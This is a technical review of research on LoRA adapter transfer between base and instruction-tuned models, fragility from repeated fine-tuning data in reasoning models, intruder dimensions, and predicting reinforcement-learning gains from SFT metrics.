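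Across all 18 models in the study, adapters raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.745. A push that is identical for every question would reach about 0.73 if it kept 85% of that gain. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that training mostly activated it. They also find that an identical push keeps less of the gain, 74%, when the adapter has to teach an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that the model could not have known.

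The similar percentages suggest that adapters work in much the same way in base and tuned models. The percentages measure the share of a gain that survives, not its size, so they don't show whether the two kinds of model learn equally well. A model that improved by 30 points and one that improved by 3 could both keep 85%. The three base models are also too few for a precise comparison with the other 14.

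A better comparison follows one model, OLMo-2 7B, through 15 checkpoints from early pretraining to the final instruction-tuned version. The shared part kept between 70% and 93% of the gain at every checkpoint. But at the early checkpoints, even the full adapter did no better on several types of task than always giving the most common answer. So the shared part can keep a high percentage of the gain even when the adapter has learned only which answers are allowed, and not how to choose between them.

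### Learning rate, format and task

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain some of the harm from direct training. Ruan and colleagues used one rate for every model and method, so a rate that suited the base models may have been too high for the tuned ones. Wu and colleagues searched for good rates when they varied the size of the LoRA adapter on Llama-3.2-1B. With the largest adapter, direct training lowered the average from 29.97 to 28.47, even at the best of four rates. But a rate close to zero would have left the score almost unchanged, so they evidently didn't try rates low enough to avoid the damage.

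In one of Nutter and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-14B, however, direct training cut the GSM8K score from 82% to 3%, and lower learning rates reduced the damage only by weakening the intended behaviour. Researchers can also weaken a change after training. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, trained adapters on about 17,000 Portuguese oil-drilling reports. Applying them at less than full strength made the models' answers more similar to the reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B's similarity score rose by 3.1 points to 71.9, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 5.3 points to 68.5. Adapters trained on the base model and moved to the tuned one still did better than those trained directly on the tuned model.

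The format of the training data matters too. Chat models expect a chat template, a fixed layout of markers separating the user's text from the model's. The drilling reports and invented documents did not use one. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained on conversations containing bad medical advice, 15.0% of the directly trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With an adapter trained on the base model in the same template, 0.13% of answers were misaligned at normal strength and 15.8% at triple strength. Testing only at normal strength would have made it look as if the base model had learned almost nothing.

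The wording of the examples can reverse a result. Huang and colleagues made a second set of solutions in which GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reasoning and Qwen3-8B supplied the connecting phrases. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's OJBench score from 18.75 to 25.43, whereas solutions written entirely by GPT-OSS-120B had lowered it to 8.73. They attribute the difference mainly to style. A model with heavy post-training already has its own reasoning style, and examples in another style can disrupt it.

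Direct training also causes fewer problems when the model has a lot to learn. On ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, Wu and colleagues' direct training raised the score of the 11-billion-weight Llama-3.2-Vision from 22.1 to 74.4, and Shadow-FT raised it to 74.1. By contrast, Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively in maths and code, so training on 2,000 general examples could teach them little but could disrupt much of what they had learned.

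### Base models that have already seen instructions

Some base models outside the OLMo-3 family were also trained on instruction data before post-training. According to the Qwen2 Technical Report (2024), Qwen2's pretraining data, like that of earlier Qwen models, included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve instruction following. It also included text written by earlier Qwen models. Developers who add no instruction data may still collect chatbot conversations from the web, and some base models refuse harmful requests before post-training.

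This makes a small difference between the two versions hard to interpret. Instruction tuning may have changed little, or the base model may already have had many of the same changes. Results from different model families are also hard to combine, because their base models were trained on different amounts of instruction data. Many of the experiments here use Qwen models, and Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base formatted its answer to a programming problem much as an instruction-tuned model would. But the same base model failed under RL in *PEARL*, so some familiarity with instructions evidently does not prepare a model for every format.

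Models with documented training data allow a more precise comparison. The OLMo-3 checkpoint that Nutter and colleagues used as their base had already seen instruction data. An adapter trained on that checkpoint still left the final model's preferences intact, while one trained after SFT changed them. Some exposure to instructions therefore didn't remove the difference between the two stages.

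## Reasoning models with equal scores that a later training stage separates

Base and instruction-tuned models differ in many ways, so when one turns out worse after further training, it is hard to say which difference was responsible. A cleaner test makes several versions of one model that differ in a single respect but score the same, then gives them all the same extra training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) used this design with a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The versions differed mainly in how many times they had seen the same worked solutions.

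Repetition is common in this kind of training. In two well-known recipes for teaching a model to reason, s1 and LIMO, the model trains on a thousand worked solutions or fewer, going through them 5 times in s1 and 15 times in LIMO. Tests at the end of such training show no harm from the repetition. But developers often train a reasoning model again for another purpose, and Sheikh wanted to know whether the model would still reason as well afterward.

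### Three versions of one model

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems. The test used 221 of the harder maths problems in MATH-500, with four sampled answers to each. The training texts were the base model's own correct solutions to other maths problems, so they had almost nothing new to teach it. Every version got a LoRA adapter and 140 updates (steps that adjust the weights), with 32 texts in each. That makes 4,480 places to fill, and the versions filled them differently:

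- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, 7.7 times each on average.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to 4,480 different problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution model went through the drilled model's 579 problems in the same order and just as often, but saw a different correct solution at each visit.

After this training the three models solved 95.4%, 94.6% and 94.6% of the test problems. Sheikh had decided beforehand to treat the drilled and once-trained models as matched in accuracy if their scores were less than 5 points apart, and they were. The base model solves nearly all of these problems, so the test is poorly suited to showing differences. But the drilled and once-trained models also scored about the same on 59 harder problems from the AIME contest, at 69.9% and 69.5%.

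### What the later stages did

Sheikh then trained each model on material that does not teach it to solve maths problems. The realistic stage was one epoch (a single pass) of instruction tuning on 8,544 everyday instructions, at the same learning rate as the reasoning training. Two stress tests were shorter and harsher, with 20 updates at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions. The other, the answer-only test, used puzzles whose target responses gave a bare answer with no working. These are the percentages of maths problems solved:

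| Model | Before the later stage | After one epoch of instructions | After the instruction stress test | After the answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Sheikh summarises each comparison as an extra loss, which is how many more points one model lost than another, with each measured from its own starting score. For the drilled and once-trained models after one epoch it is

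(95.4 − 86.0) − (94.6 − 94.8) = 9.4 + 0.2 = 9.6 points

The 95% interval, 6.9 to 12.4, allows for the choice of test problems but not for random variation in training. The same calculation gives 36.2 points for the instruction stress test and 73.1 for the answer-only one.

The learning rate of the later stage affected the damage more than its length did. At the ordinary rate, the drilled model's extra loss on the instructions was 12.6 points after 20 updates and 13.1 after 60. At triple the rate, it was 36.2 points after 20 updates and 55.2 after 60. The damage also depended on the number of drilling passes. In the instruction stress test, models drilled for 1.1 and 3.3 passes lost about one point each, a model drilled for 5 passes lost 9.5, and the model drilled for the full 7.7 passes lost 36.1.

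### Repeated texts or too few problems

The damage to the drilled model could have come from seeing each text many times or from seeing far fewer problems than the once-trained model. The fresh-solution model rules out the second explanation, because it trained on only the same 579 problems as the drilled model and still scored within a point of the once-trained model at every stage. In the stress tests, the drilled model lost 36.4 and 72.5 points more than the fresh-solution model. Sheikh had registered in advance that a gap of at least 20 points would be enough to attribute the damage to the repeated texts.

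The drilled model also lost accuracy in the stress tests when the training texts came from a stronger model, as they do in s1 and LIMO. Sheikh repeated the experiment with solutions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the drilled model fell from 95.0% to 33.7% in one stress test and 1.1% in the other. Models that saw each of these solutions about once stayed above 94%. A larger Qwen model with 35 billion weights and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano showed the same pattern. The size of the gap is harder to interpret for the larger Qwen model, because the instruction stress test also cut its untrained base version from 96.0% to 48.1%.

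Repetition does not always do this much harm. In an exploratory test on arithmetic puzzles, one model was trained to imitate successful solutions from an RL run, with each solution repeated 7.7 times. Its score fell from 61.2% to 2.6% in the answer-only stress test. Another model was trained to imitate a computer solver's derivations for the same puzzles, with each repeated 11.1 times, and its score fell only from 58.9% to 40.6%. The solver's derivations were short and unlike the model's own writing, and the model learned a new procedure from them. Sheikh did not test which of these differences mattered.

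Sheikh registered 87 predictions with numerical thresholds over the whole project. Twenty-four failed at least in part, and three could not be judged. Twelve of the failures concern the arithmetic puzzles. The predictions about the drilled and fresh-solution models in the table held, which makes it unlikely that Sheikh picked the main comparison after seeing the results.

### Forced and free accuracy

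All the maths scores so far are forced accuracy. Sheikh began every response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning block, so the model always reasoned before answering. Free accuracy is measured without adding the marker. The base model scored 94.7% forced but only 74.7% free, while the three trained models scored between 94% and 96% both ways. So the reasoning training taught the model to reason by default but did not make it better at maths.

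Later training can remove a model's habit of opening a reasoning block unprompted, make its reasoning worse, or both. After the instruction stress test, none of the 9-billion-weight models that Sheikh checked opened a block unprompted, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models then differed by 35.4 points in forced accuracy but only 9.7 points in free accuracy, which hid most of the difference because both models had dropped so low.

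The once-trained model's forced score of 94.7% shows that it kept the ability after this stage, but anyone who used the model without opening the reasoning block for it would find it badly damaged too. The answer-only stress test did less damage in this respect, leaving the once-trained model with a free accuracy of 74.2%.

### Suppressed or erased

The drilled model's forced responses often failed because they ended too soon. After the answer-only stress test, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model, and almost half of its responses stopped within 100 tokens. Sheikh first tried to fix this without training. Whenever a response ended early or lacked a final answer in the required format, Sheikh added "Wait" and let the model continue. This recovered 41% of the extra loss from the instruction stress test and 6.5% from the answer-only one. Preventing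 the model from ending its turn before it closed the reasoning block worked no better. It recovered 43% of the model's loss after the first test and nothing after the second, where the model mostly kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

By a rule that Sheikh had fixed in advance, the failure of the "Wait" prompts to recover half of the extra loss counted as evidence that the ability was gone. A further-training test then overturned that reading. Sheikh trained the broken models on the base model's correct solutions to problems that none of them had seen, and measured the share of the gap that closed after k updates:

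R_k = (a_k − a_0) / (a_ref − a_0)

Here a_0 is the broken model's accuracy, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same stress test. The drilled model went from 59.3% to 84.7% after one update and 93.9% after five. Since a_ref was 94.7%, the five updates, which used only 160 examples, closed 34.6 of the 35.4 missing points, or 98%. After the answer-only stress test, five updates raised the drilled model from 22.5% to 92.8%, closing 97% of the gap. The once-trained model barely changed when Sheikh gave it the same training, so the examples did not simply make every model better at the test.

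Training on maths could still have retaught the drilled models some maths, so Sheikh also trained the drilled models on the base model's answers to chat prompts from non-maths sources. These answers followed the reasoning format (open the block, think, close it, answer) but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed 98% and 97% of the two gaps. Sheikh concluded that the later stage had suppressed the drilled model's reasoning rather than erased it, and dropped the claim that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

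This seems right, though the design made erasure unlikely. The original weights were still in place beneath the adapter, and with those weights alone the model could already solve 94.7% of the problems. Recovering that ability took surprisingly little training after prompting had failed. Researchers use the same kind of test to check whether "unlearning" has removed knowledge from a model.

### What repetition had changed beforehand

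Comparing each trained model directly with the base model could have identified the drilled model before the later stages. Sheikh scored the base model's solutions with each trained model. Their log-probability was 0.111 nats per token lower under the drilled model than under the base model, so each token lost about 10% of its probability on average. The difference was 0.0004 nats for the once-trained model. Most of the drilled model's shift came from places where its most likely token was the same as the base model's but had a higher probability. This narrows the output distribution, much as instruction tuning often does.

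The narrowing does not explain the damage by itself. Sheikh trained a "sharpened" model on 4,453 solutions that the base model had sampled at a low temperature, which favors its most likely choices. The sharpened model's output probabilities shifted three-quarters as far as the drilled model's, but in both stress tests its loss was within two points of the once-trained model's. A developer could therefore use the shift as a warning sign, but some models that show it will be undamaged.

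Sheikh's account of the damage instead concerns the adapter. In the product BA that the adapter adds to the weights, B starts at zero. When an update changes both factors, the weights move by

(B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) − BA = B·ΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA

The last term is tiny, the first grows with B, and the second grows with A. The optimizer, Adam, takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so an adapter with larger factors moves the weights further at each update. Drilling had made B about twice as large as in the once-trained model (a norm of 27.8 compared with 14.2). Sheikh predicted that the drilled model's weights would move at least twice as far in the first five updates of the instruction stress test, and they moved 2.4 times as far. Much of the difference came from the output layer, and without that layer the ratio was 1.7. One guess is that repetition enlarges B because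 the same texts produce the same gradients, which may add up over several passes instead of partly cancelling.

The account does not explain the size of the loss. At the ordinary learning rate, the weights kept changing between 20 updates and a full epoch, but the extra loss stayed between about 10 and 13 points. Among models drilled for about eight passes, the size of B varied by only a few percent, while the loss in the instruction stress test ranged from 12 to 62 points.

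### When the effect shrinks or disappears

In the experiments above, the later stage continued to train the same adapter. When Sheikh instead merged each adapter into the model's weights and started the later stage with a new one, the drilled model's extra loss after one epoch of instructions was 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.5. Sheikh had predicted at least 5 points, and this failed prediction revealed the most important limit on the findings. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not account for the result, because the drilled model still lost 9.2 points when it continued its old adapter under the new schedule. The extra loss was also small, at 1.5 points, when Sheikh trained all the weights for one epoch after merging.

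This makes the realistic stage less alarming. Someone who downloads an ordinary released model has no old adapter to continue, so the 9.6-point loss mainly concerns developers who keep training the same adapter. The reasoning training in s1 and LIMO also changed all the weights, which Sheikh did not test. But a new adapter does not fully protect the model. In the instruction stress test, the drilled model still had an extra loss of 9.4 points, even though the new adapters moved both models' weights almost equally far. The drilled weights are therefore fragile in themselves, as those of some models with very long pretraining seem to be, and the larger factors do not explain this fragility.

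Sheikh also found that mixing in old training data helps. When 2 of the 32 examples in each batch came from the model's own reasoning texts, the extra loss in a gentler stage of 60 updates fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the stress tests, the drilled model ended at 91.5% and 55.8% with the same mixture, compared with 59.3% and 22.5% without it.

The size of the effect is unpredictable. Across four sets of drilled solutions for the same base model, the extra loss in the instruction stress test was 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points. The set with the smallest extra loss in that test had an extra loss of 88.6 points in the answer-only stress test, which was worse than the original drilled set. A model's durability therefore depends on the later training as well as on the model, and ranking models after only one later training stage can be misleading.

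The result does not carry over to a skill that the base model lacked. Sheikh trained the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, a task it had solved only 0.2% of the time. After training, the drilled model solved 37.9%, the fresh-solution model 58.1% and the once-trained model 66.3%, so repetition had mainly reduced learning. In the gentler later stage, the drilled model lost 11.3 points and the once-trained model lost 15.5, but these losses were 30% and 23% of their starting scores. Which model lost more depends on the unit because the models started from different scores, a problem that matching avoids. After the instruction stress test, all three scored below 0.5%.

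### Intruder dimensions

Older work looks for hidden differences in the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a task through either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On MNLI, for example, the small language model RoBERTa scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and between 86.8% and 87.4% with LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 64.

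To compare the weights, Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part turns the component of the input along one direction, vᵢ, into output along another direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ sets its strength. The uᵢ are at right angles to one another, as are the vᵢ. If fine-tuning only adjusts what is already there, each strong direction in the new matrix should resemble one in the old matrix. An intruder dimension is a strong direction that resembles none of them. In the usual test, it is one of the ten strongest directions in the tuned matrix, and its cosine similarity to every original direction is below 0.5. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

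In a high-dimensional space, a direction can have a low cosine with every one of the perpendicular directions that together span the space. In two dimensions, any direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes. In n dimensions, that minimum falls to 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for a matrix with 4,096 dimensions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found many intruder dimensions in models trained with low-rank adapters, though few or none in RoBERTa at rank 64, and generally none after full fine-tuning. Their appendix reports an exception in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, where the two methods produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions.

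A test of forgetting revealed the difference that the task score missed. For RoBERTa, forgetting was measured as how much worse the model had become at predicting text like its pretraining data. Across RoBERTa's training runs and epochs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with task accuracy. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. A high learning rate increases both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so these correlations can't show that one causes the other.

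Shuttleworth and colleagues ran a better test by changing the intruder dimensions directly. They multiplied the singular value of the strongest one in each matrix by a factor λ. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths with rank 256, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and reduced task accuracy by 0.1%. With rank 16, the same change removed 47% of the forgetting but reduced task accuracy by 15%, so the intruder dimensions evidently contributed to task accuracy there. When they instead weakened an original direction of similar strength in RoBERTa, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting. They cannot cause all of it, because full fine-tuning created almost no intruder dimensions but usually caused more forgetting than LoRA.

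The order reversed when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row. The LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each new task added intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged the adapter and started a new one before every task, the same step that protected Sheikh's drilled model for one epoch. That step evidently doesn't protect every skill through a long series of stages, although a small classifier and a reasoning model may behave differently.

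Later papers question parts of this account. *VeFA* (2025) objects that a permutation can lower the cosine similarity between old and new directions without any loss of knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat a count of intruder dimensions as a measure of forgetting, but it doesn't affect the experiment with λ, which measured forgetting separately. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly the same forgetting for every rank from 1 to 32 when two tasks use sufficiently different directions. On real benchmarks, forgetting was only approximately independent of rank, so the advantage of higher ranks probably depends on which tasks follow one another.

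Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder dimension should appear. They treat it as a threshold:

s* = θ̄ / (γ · σ₁(BA))

Here θ̄ is a critical strength that they calculate from the singular values of the original matrix, γ is the adapter's scaling factor, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the trained adapter's product. If s* is below 1, the adapter should create an intruder dimension at its normal strength. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers they scanned, but assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did equally well (83%). However, the formula was good at predicting which layers would have intruder dimensions, which such a constant can't do.

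The formula also explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates them. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread the change over more than 300 directions, so even the strongest was 100 to 200 times too weak. A rank-16 adapter has to concentrate its change in at most 16 directions.

Xie and Alanwar then strengthened only the layers above the threshold, or only those below it, while keeping the total size of the added change equal. In Mistral 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the loss in nats, so lower is better) rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. In Qwen and Llama, the damage was only about 1.5 times as great above the threshold, so the location of a change matters much more in some models than in others. Halving Mistral's learning rate cut the share of matrices with intruder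 dimensions from 91% to 27% and the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12, while the GSM8K score rose from 64.6% to 68.8%.

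## Fine-tuned models whose scores do not predict what reinforcement learning adds

In Sheikh's experiments, the later training stage taught something other than maths. More often, developers follow SFT with RL on the same kind of problem. RL is expensive, so they usually apply it only to the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest benchmark score. This works only if scores before RL predict scores after it, and Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that they often don't.

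### Repeated data and short examples

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. They first trained the models to reproduce worked maths solutions written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed, using 64 attempts per problem and averaging across seven maths benchmarks.

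Repeating the same solutions during SFT improved Mistral's SFT score for up to four epochs, but its score after RL levelled off after two. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on varied solutions without repetition scored 5 points lower before RL than models trained on repeated solutions, but 5.9 points higher after it. Some of the models trained on repeated solutions also had a higher learning rate, so repetition may not explain the whole reversal.

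In most experiments, two epochs on half the solutions gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. The best amount of repetition depends on the task, though. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that learn to navigate software screens, with one to five epochs of SFT before RL. The agent with one epoch earned lower rewards at first but finished with the highest.

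Choosing short solutions has a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly, and its SFT score rises faster than with randomly chosen solutions. But after RL, models trained on short solutions scored clearly lower than those trained on randomly chosen ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that easy examples teach less of the reasoning that RL builds on.

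Qwen3-4B-Base behaved differently from the other two models. SFT raised its score substantially, but in most cases its score after RL stayed the same or fell. It finished visibly higher only when the SFT data included the longest solutions.

### What an R² of 0.43 means

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Kang and colleagues drew the best straight line through the scores before and after RL, and measured its fit as

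R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a model's score after RL, ŷᵢ is the score that the line predicts from its SFT score, and ȳ is the average score after RL. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average for every model gives 0.

The result was 0.43, so the SFT score accounts for 43% of the variation in final scores. Models with higher SFT scores tended to finish higher, with a moderate correlation of about 0.66. But the typical error is still about 75% as large as it would be from predicting the average every time, so a developer who relies on SFT scores could easily pick the wrong checkpoint.

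### Pass@k and why RL needs some successes

One of the two better predictors that Kang and colleagues found is pass@k at a large k, where one success in k attempts is enough. To see why it might help, imagine two models that each take a test of 100 problems:

- Model A solves 30 problems every time and never solves the other 70.
- Model B solves 25 problems every time, solves 50 one time in ten, and never solves the other 25.

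Both models have a pass@1 of 30%, since model B gets 25 + 50 × 0.1 = 30 problems right on average. With 64 attempts, model A still solves only 30. Model B's chance of solving any given one of its 50 uncertain problems at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%, so its pass@64 is about 75%.

RL can use those occasional successes. Kang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem (16 in their case). The method then compares each answer's reward rᵢ, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with the rewards of the whole group:

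Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Model A would learn nothing from any of the 100 problems. On the 50 uncertain problems, 81% of Model B's groups would contain at least one right answer, which RL could reinforce.

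To estimate pass@k, an experimenter can draw n answers to a problem, with n larger than k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. If one answer in 256 is correct, for example, the problem adds 0.25 to the total for pass@64. Averaging over all such choices is less noisy than drawing 64 answers once.

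A high pass@k can also reflect lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers below 1,000, so even uniform guessing would solve about 6% of the problems within 64 attempts. RL may also lead a model to solve problems it failed in every sampled attempt, because practice on other problems may make a correct solution more likely. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that, on each of two versions of a programming benchmark, their model after RL solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed in all 128 attempts.

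### How much the predictions improved

Kang and colleagues' other predictor is the loss on worked solutions that the model did not see during SFT. When SFT repeats the same examples many times, this held-out loss eventually rises even while the benchmark score is still improving, a sign that the model is fitting its particular training texts. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL.

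To test the predictors, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to some of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the others, repeating this for 100 random splits. They also calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is correct. They varied the number of examples and epochs in one set of experiments, and which solutions the models saw in the other.

| Models and what varied | Measure | From pass@1 | From held-out loss | From pass@64 |
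|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount and epochs | R² | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama, amount and epochs | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, amount and epochs | R² | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, amount and epochs | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of solutions | R² | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of solutions | Rank correlation | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of solutions | R² | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |
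| Mistral, choice of solutions | Rank correlation | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The lower half omits held-out loss because no single set of held-out examples allows a fair comparison between models trained on different kinds of solutions.

These are large improvements, but each figure comes from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, and the R² values vary a lot with how the models are split between fitting and prediction. The Llama baseline is 0.57 when fitted on 5 models and used to predict 11, but 0.64 with an even split. Kang and colleagues left Qwen out of these tests because its final scores were so similar, so the figures describe only the two model families in which SFT made a clear difference.

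*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports the use of pass@k, reporting that pretraining checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally have a higher pass@k after RL too. Predicting this is easier than predicting how fine-tuned versions of one model will compare after RL, because early and late pretraining checkpoints differ far more in ability.

### Two base models and a number game

Pass@k counts successes regardless of how the model reached them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning itself in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar, low accuracy,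 but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers from before RL:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers

Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. During RL, Qwen's accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout.

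This comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused the gap, so Gandhi and colleagues "primed" Llama before RL by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. After priming with backtracking, alone or combined with other behaviours, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Llama finished at only 30–35% when the priming examples contained an empty chain of thought, or one of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, so longer answers alone did not help.

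Priming Llama with attempts that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct ones, so it is unlikely that Llama simply learned Countdown solutions from Claude. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general maths text rich in the four behaviours, and it then matched Qwen after RL. Training on a control text with few of these behaviours led to little improvement.

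This is good evidence that some habit of searching and checking causes the later gain, at least for small models on this game. It is weaker evidence about each behaviour separately, because every priming set that displayed any of these behaviours included backtracking. The experiment therefore can't show what verification or subgoal setting would do without it.

### Equal pass@k before RL, different scores after it

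Even a match on pass@k doesn't guarantee the same result. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 records of an agent working in a computer terminal. Ordinary SFT trains the model only on the agent's commands and reasoning. The alternative also trains it to predict what the terminal prints in reply, using the same records. Both versions then went through the same RL. These are the 4-billion-weight models' scores before and after RL on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing:

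| SFT trained on | Terminal-Bench pass@1 | Terminal-Bench pass@16 | Aider pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's text only | 4.5 → 5.6 | 16.9 → 18.0 | 1.4 → 9.7 |
| Agent's text and terminal output | 4.4 → 7.2 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 1.0 → 13.9 |

The difference was clearest in code editing, where the version that finished ahead had started slightly behind. Among the models with 8 billion weights, the version trained on terminal output finished behind on Terminal-Bench at pass@1 (11.0 compared with 12.3) but ahead at pass@16 (27.0 compared with 23.6). The published error estimates cover random variation between test attempts but not between training runs, so repeating the training runs would strengthen the comparison.

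Measuring how well the model predicted terminal output before RL could have revealed that ordinary SFT had made it worse at this than the original, even though the two versions began RL with similar rewards and entropy. This measurement is again a loss on text the model doesn't have to produce in the benchmark.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found cases on logic puzzles where neither pass@1 nor pass@k at a large k, measured before RL, predicted how the models would rank after it. One form of SFT, which trains only on tokens that the model already finds likely, gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score before RL and its worst after. They attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the SFT and RL data. SFT examples come from another model and often contain continuations that the model being trained would rarely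 generate. RL trains on the model's own attempts, which therefore seldom include those continuations.

Their remedy gives less weight to a token when the model would be unlikely to produce the rest of the example. With a discount factor γ of at most 1, the weight of token t in an example of T tokens is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) · Πⱼ₌ₜ₊₁…T [p_model(yⱼ) / p_source(yⱼ)]

where each p is the probability of token yⱼ given the text before it, and the source is the model that wrote the example. In the most favourable comparison, this kind of weighting raised the puzzle score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%.

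### Experiments in which RL closed the gap

In other experiments, the starting point made little difference to final scores. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small experimental Qwen model on three sets of reasoning examples, written by Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. After long and stable RL, all three versions reached comparable scores on 90 competition problems. They conclude that differences between starting points "are expected to vanish given prolonged RL training".

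That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. All three sets came from strong reasoning models, so all three versions had probably learned to check their work and backtrack, unlike Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' study. The experiment also didn't compare different amounts of repetition, or short solutions with long ones.

Liu and colleagues found that RL narrowed the gap between two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reversing it. They fine-tuned one version on a smaller set of solutions and the other on a larger set, then trained both with several stages of RL on maths. The gap on AIME 2024 fell from 6.6 points to 1.6, or from about two problems to half a problem. On a programming benchmark, it fell from 5.5 points to 1.6, although this RL included no programming. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started 9.4 points behind the stronger version on AIME 2025, and a substantial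 gap remained after RL.

These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding because the models in the two studies differed for different reasons. Liu and colleagues' stronger model was trained on more data, which gave it a real advantage. In Kang and colleagues' reversals, the higher SFT score came from repeating data or choosing easy examples.

### Why some differences last

What RL adds depends on the number of training steps, the limit on response length, and whether training stays stable. Gandhi and colleagues stopped after 250 steps. Kang and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, whereas Zheng and colleagues allowed more than 65,000. Zheng and colleagues also found that training could collapse without a correction for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights. When RL is unstable, the final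 ranking of models may partly reflect which run collapsed first.

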